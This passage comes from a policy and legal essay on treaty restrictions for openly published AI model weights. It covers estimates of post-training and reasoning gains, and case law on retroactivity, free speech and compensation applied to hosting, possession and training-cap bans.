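For example, the model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several tests, even though GPT-3 had used about twenty times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent as much compute as its original training. Asking a model to think step by step required no training and gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests, though the model then used about ten times as much compute to answer.

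Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance on at least one test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and several by more than a twentyfold increase would. The techniques that involved fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. MIRI's cap would have allowed most of these for gpt-oss-120b, because it amounts to about 2 per cent of that model's original training compute.

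The individual figures are rough because they come from other researchers' published results, and they apply to particular tests. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 times on tests of instruction-following, but no gain on many other tests.

Since 2023, developers have started teaching models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so someone who downloads K3 can't expect to gain as much by adding these abilities again. Post-training is also no longer always cheap, as R1's reasoning stage shows. Davidson and colleagues' estimates therefore probably overstate how much the older techniques would add to a 2026 model. Both changes also mean that a cap on post-training prevents more now than it would have in 2023.

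Longer reasoning still offers large gains. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, a University of Oxford paper by Ord, uses test results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare longer reasoning with further training. Ord finds that a developer typically has to do 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing per answer. If the same relationship holds for smaller steps, ten times as much reasoning is worth about 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

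Suppose a company has given an old model 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning and wants to give it 10^24, which the cap forbids. By Ord's estimate, the company could get a similar improvement by letting the model reason for ten times as long, which wouldn't break any rule on training.

The gains vary by task. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, which didn't improve the scores. In hacking, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

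Longer reasoning also takes extra computing every time someone uses the model, whereas training is done only once. If each task takes ten times as much computing, the same server completes only a tenth as many. This constrains a person with a few chips much more than the owner of a large data centre. To limit the gains from longer reasoning, a treaty would have to control the chips that run the model.

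## Whether the law allows a rule to reach copies already held

Hosting bans, training caps and chip controls would all burden people who obtained their models or hardware lawfully. Some of them would go to court, where they could argue that the new rule is retroactive, that it suppresses speech or that the government owes them compensation. No court is known to have ruled on a treaty that restricts published weights. The basic legal rules are well established, but predicting how judges would apply them to Kimi K3 requires reasoning from cases about whisky, ammunition magazines, a spy's memoirs and a program for unlocking DVDs.

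### Treaties and acts that are already over

Under Article 28 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to an act that was over, or a situation that had ceased to exist, before the treaty entered into force for that state. The parties can agree otherwise. The United States has never ratified the Convention but treats much of it as customary law.

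The wording comes almost unchanged from the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. In its commentary, the Commission recalls that Greece once tried to use a 1926 treaty to bring a claim about events of 1922 and 1923, and that the International Court of Justice refused. But if a situation began before the treaty and still exists afterwards, the treaty applies to it, and the Commission did not regard this as retroactive.

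Suppose again that a treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028 and that the United States has joined. By default, the treaty does not apply to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. But if Hugging Face still offers the files once the treaty is in force, that hosting is a present situation that the US government has to address.

A release is not a continuing act just because people go on using the weights. Crawford, in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, distinguishes a continuing breach from the lasting effects of a completed one. A torture victim's pain can last for years, but the breach ends when the torture stops. Unlawful detention remains a breach for as long as the prisoner is held. By analogy, the copies still in circulation are lasting effects of OpenAI's release, while hosting is more like detention, since the host keeps the page up and could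 take it down on any day.

The European Court of Human Rights used this distinction in a case against Greece, which had seized land without formally expropriating it. The seizure came years before Greece accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but the owners were still shut out, so the Court could hear the claim.

Hugging Face is a company, so its hosting is not itself an act of the United States, and the breach would be the government's failure to prevent the hosting. Under Article 14 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues. If members promised that nobody in their territory would hold K3, one forgotten backup could put a government in breach from the first day. Members could avoid this by promising instead to outlaw possession and take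 reasonable steps to enforce the law.

States can also make a treaty apply to events before it took effect. The Commission's example is a protocol on concessions that the Ottoman authorities had granted in Palestine. An international court held in 1924 that the protocol covered earlier violations of those concessions because its purpose was to protect them. Drafters of an AI treaty would seldom need to do this.

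The 1966 draft also obliged states not to frustrate a treaty's object while they were still negotiating it, which would have helped against a rush of releases. The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention dropped this part, so the duty now begins with signature. The Convention also lets governments apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which gives them a stronger tool after signature. They could agree to do this only for a ban on new releases.

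### Punishing the release and punishing possession

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when they committed it. Governments may not suspend this rule even in an emergency. An exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law was written with war crimes in mind and would hardly cover publishing a model. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, though its criminal code has a similar rule.

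The US Constitution separately prohibits ex post facto laws, including those that make a past act criminal or increase its punishment. Either rule would protect people from punishment for releasing gpt-oss in 2025 or downloading it before a ban, but might not protect them if they kept a copy afterwards.

The closest American precedent is the Supreme Court's 1925 decision in *Samuels v. McCurdy*. Sig Samuels kept wine, beer and spirits at home for his family and guests, all bought lawfully before 1915. In 1917 Georgia made it illegal to possess liquor even at home. Five years later a deputy sheriff seized the whole collection, and Samuels sued to stop the sheriff from destroying it.

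Samuels lost. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the law punished him only for continuing to possess the liquor after the law was passed, not for acquiring it. Georgia could also ban harmless private drinking, because other people might get access to liquor kept at home.

Justice Butler dissented. Samuels was temperate and had never sold liquor, and Butler called it fanciful to think that destroying his private supply would help suppress the liquor trade. Someone who keeps K3 on an offline disk for personal use could make the same objection. But Taft's reasoning arguably applies better to weights than to liquor, because the owner of a file can give copies to a thousand people and still have it.

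An earlier case, *Barbour v. Georgia* (1919), concerned buying liquor after a ban had been enacted but before it took effect. Georgia had approved a previous liquor law in November 1915, and it took effect the following May. Barbour was caught in June with more than a gallon of wine. The U.S. Supreme Court presumed that he had bought it between the two dates and upheld his conviction because he had known the ban was coming. The Court did not decide whether the law could apply to people who had bought liquor before it was approved, a question *Samuels* later settled against such owners. Anyone who downloaded K3 between a ban's enactment and its start would therefore have an especially weak case.

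### The presumption against retroactive statutes

The ex post facto rule covers only punishment, so Congress may pass retroactive civil laws, within limits. Courts presume that Congress did not intend a law to be retroactive. The leading case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment, and while her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims to claim damages that had not been available before. The Supreme Court held that she could not claim them for conduct that took place before the new law.

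Under *Landgraf*, a court first asks whether Congress clearly said how far back the statute reaches. If not, the court asks whether applying it would impair rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would, the court presumes that the statute doesn't apply. But a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans. The Court gave the example of a gambling ban, which harms someone who has already begun to build a casino but still governs future conduct.

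A company that built its customer service on K3 resembles the casino owner. A statute that stopped it from using the model in 2028 would be prospective, even if the company lost a lot of money. But making Moonshot's American partners pay for harm caused by their 2026 release would be retroactive, and Congress would have to state plainly that it intended the statute to apply that way.

Whether a person can still obey a rule is a good rough test of whether it is retroactive, but *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012) shows a limit. Congress had allowed permanent residents with certain convictions to be refused re-entry after short trips abroad. The government argued that the law regulated only future travel, and Vartelas could have obeyed it by staying home. The Supreme Court still found the law retroactive when applied to a conviction that predated it, because the law penalized him for the conviction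 rather than the trip.

If Congress denied a training licence to every company that had published a large model before 2028, a court might see the rule as a new penalty for the old release. The Court treated laws aimed at a present danger differently, such as bans on gun possession by people with a history of serious mental illness. A ban on keeping dangerous weights is probably a law of this kind.

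### A DVD program and a spy's memoirs

Free speech is a more serious obstacle, and two courts have dealt with material that was already everywhere when the case reached them.

The film industry encrypted DVDs with a system that it kept secret and licensed to manufacturers. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS, which broke the encryption, appeared online. In November, industry lawyers sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, the industry had found at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, that had shown or linked to the program. When the industry sued, opponents handed out copies at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

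A judge ordered Andrew Bunner, one of many defendants, to stop publishing DeCSS. The judge feared that if posting a secret online destroyed its protection, thieves would post faster and more widely. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that such an order does not necessarily violate free speech, provided trade secret law justifies it. The court then sent the case back to a lower court to check whether the facts justified the order against Bunner.

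In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), a California Court of Appeal held that trade secret law did not justify an order barring Bunner from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The industry could not show that its encryption method was still secret when Bunner posted the program, and by the time it sued, the people most interested in DeCSS could already get it. Because the order could not protect a secret that no longer existed, it burdened more speech than necessary and was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning an order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The judges stressed that they were ruling on a limited record and that posting something online does not always destroy its secrecy.

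The British case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a retired MI5 officer. The government obtained a temporary injunction against the Observer and the Guardian on 11 July 1986. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 06 December 1991 vol 200 cc249-50W* (1991), the book came out in the United States on 14 July 1987, and the government obtained another injunction, against the Sunday Times, two days later. Readers brought American copies into Britain, and the government did not try to stop them because it expected an import ban to fail.

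The British courts eventually refused a permanent injunction, as *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990) records, because publication abroad had destroyed any secrecy. The newspapers challenged the temporary injunctions at the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* in November 1991. By fourteen votes to ten, the judges accepted the injunctions up to the end of July 1987, while the government was still trying to prevent disclosure. They unanimously rejected the injunctions after that date, because protecting the reputation of the security service and discouraging other memoirs were not good enough reasons to suppress a book that people could already read.

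### A lost secret and a danger in use

Both cases help people who want to keep hosting K3, since copies of it are at least as widespread as copies of DeCSS were. But the comparison is imperfect, because another disclosure of a widely known secret does little further harm, while a model can cause new harm each time someone uses it. A government takedown aimed at reducing use would achieve something if it kept K3 from some people who would have used it for fraud, even with thousands of copies left.

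A federal case about the same DVD program supports this view. Film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted DeCSS, under a copyright statute that prohibits tools for breaking encryption, so they did not have to prove that anything was secret. Corley argued that a court order was pointless because the program was already available elsewhere. The trial judge replied that this argument would let people break the law simply because others were doing so. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court upheld the order. It agreed that computer code is speech, but it applied a less strict test because it found that the statute was aimed at what the program does, not at any idea it expresses.

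*Corley* is the better American precedent for a hosting ban, while *Bunner* shows the risk of relying on trade secret law. Under the intermediate scrutiny applied in *Corley*, the government must show an important interest and avoid restricting substantially more speech than necessary. It would have to explain why banning K3 in America helps when Moonshot still offers it from Beijing. Evidence that takedowns discourage casual users would therefore matter in court, at least if the government's concern was fraud.

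In 2016 another appeals court considered files that are dangerous in themselves, designs for 3D-printed guns. The group Defense Distributed wanted to publish them, and the State Department required it to get approval first. The judges refused to suspend that requirement while the group's lawsuit continued, partly because the files would stay online permanently even if the government later won. They did not decide whether the requirement violated free speech. Their argument is strong for an unpublished model but much weaker for K3, whose files are already permanently online.

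### Whether weights are speech

The cases about code do not settle whether weights are protected speech. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, which is one reason judges have protected it. Nobody reads a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks, but researchers do study them to understand how models work, and publishing a model is a way of sharing a scientific result. Mark and Scher doubt that weights count as protected speech. Until a court rules, a careful drafter would assume they have some protection.

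A requirement to obtain permission before posting any model is a prior restraint, which is much harder to defend than a statute that fines people after they host K3. Drafters would also do better to base the list of banned models on measured abilities than on the opinions a model expresses or the country it comes from.

Keeping a file at home could be harder to prohibit than sharing it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home, but it added that this did not protect private possession of other things, such as drugs or guns. *Stanley* is an obstacle to a possession ban if weights are more like a film, while *Samuels* probably governs if they are more like a gun. A judge might also find that the danger from the weights outweighs the privacy interest, as the Court did in 1990 when it upheld a ban on possessing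 child sexual abuse images.

In Europe, a restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights wrote in *Observer and Guardian v The United Kingdom* that prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which loses its value quickly. K3 also loses value as newer models appear.

### Whether holders must be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Samuels received no compensation. Taft reasoned that Georgia had not paid owners when it took away their right to sell, transport or give away liquor, and he saw no reason for it to start paying for the little that remained. He added that owners had known for years that a state might prohibit liquor. In *Corneli v. Moore* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court had likewise refused compensation to people whose whisky was stuck in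 a government-supervised warehouse when national prohibition began.

In 2022 Rhode Island banned gun magazines holding more than ten rounds, including ones people already owned. Owners had 180 days to modify them permanently, surrender them to the police, or sell or transfer them to a licensed dealer or someone in another state. In *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the owners were unlikely to prove that the state had taken their property. The law restricted what they could have, and it left them ways to keep some of the magazines' value. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

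This was a preliminary ruling, and people with a copy of K3 would have fewer choices than the magazine owners. For example, letting them send the files abroad would defeat the ban. Their lawyers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. But a court would probably not require compensation for deleting a public model, because the government received the raisins and nobody would receive the deleted weights.

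Even if compensation were owed, it would be small. American courts normally award the market value of the property and exclude lost business. A copy of K3 has almost no market value because anyone could download it for free. The owner could still use the disk and chips for other models.

Unlike a copy of public weights, a private model built from them may be a trade secret. If a ban covered everything derived from Alibaba's Qwen, Thomson Reuters would lose its own large model, which it paid to train and which no one else can download. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property, which the government may have to pay for if it takes it. Thomson Reuters would have a plausible claim to compensation, though *Samuels* would still count against it.

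Legislatures can pay compensation even where no court would require it. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it compensated owners for their guns but not dealers for their lost trade. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a distributor's complaint about this in 2000. A treaty could likewise have members pay for privately trained models but not for the profits a company expected from them.

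### What drafters would have to write

The table applies these rules to the main options. Its entries are inferences from the cases, and a national court could disagree with any of them.

| Option | What the text should say about time | Grace period | Duty on holders | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt old models | The ban does not cover identified models published before the cut-off | None needed | None, or registration | None |
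| Ban hosting | The ban covers any offering after entry into force, whenever the model came out | Days or weeks | Remove the files | Probably none |
| Ban possession | The ban covers keeping a copy after a stated day, however the holder got it | Several months | Delete, or register for an exception | Probably none for public copies, possibly some for private derivatives |
| Cap further training | All training after entry into force counts, including the rest of an unfinished run | Enough to finish or stop current runs | Report larger runs | Probably none |
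| Control chips | The duties cover existing chips as well as new ones | Months, by size of cluster | Declare or move the chips | Yes, if a government takes the chips |

An exemption from a possession ban has to be explicit, and it should say whether members may withdraw it. California banned the sale of large magazines in 2000 but let people keep the ones they had, then ended that permission in 2016. A federal appeals court upheld the later ban in March 2025. People who plan to build on an exempt model would want to know whether they could lose their exemption too.

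Arms treaties show how to write a duty to destroy. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members thirty days to declare their stocks and ten years to destroy them, and the United States did not finish until 2023. Deleting a file takes seconds and is much easier than burning nerve gas safely, so a ban on weights could set a far shorter deadline. Holders would spend that time finding backups and moving businesses to another model. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines gave members four years to destroy their stocks but lets them keep a small number to train people in finding and clearing mines. A similar clause could let safety researchers keep banned weights.

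Requiring people to register their copies could violate their privilege against self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal sawn-off shotgun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. A government would therefore have to open a register of weights while possession was still lawful, or promise that nobody would face prosecution for registering. Companies cannot claim this privilege, so the difficulty concerns individuals. The government should also ask for hashes instead of the files. If it collected private models, it could owe their owners money for disclosing them, and its collection would be an obvious target for thieves.

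Finally, each member has to write the treaty's terms into a clear national law. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox, and American prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the statute covered such a local crime. If Congress wanted a ban on K3 to apply to a student with a copy on a home computer, it would have to state that clearly in the statute.
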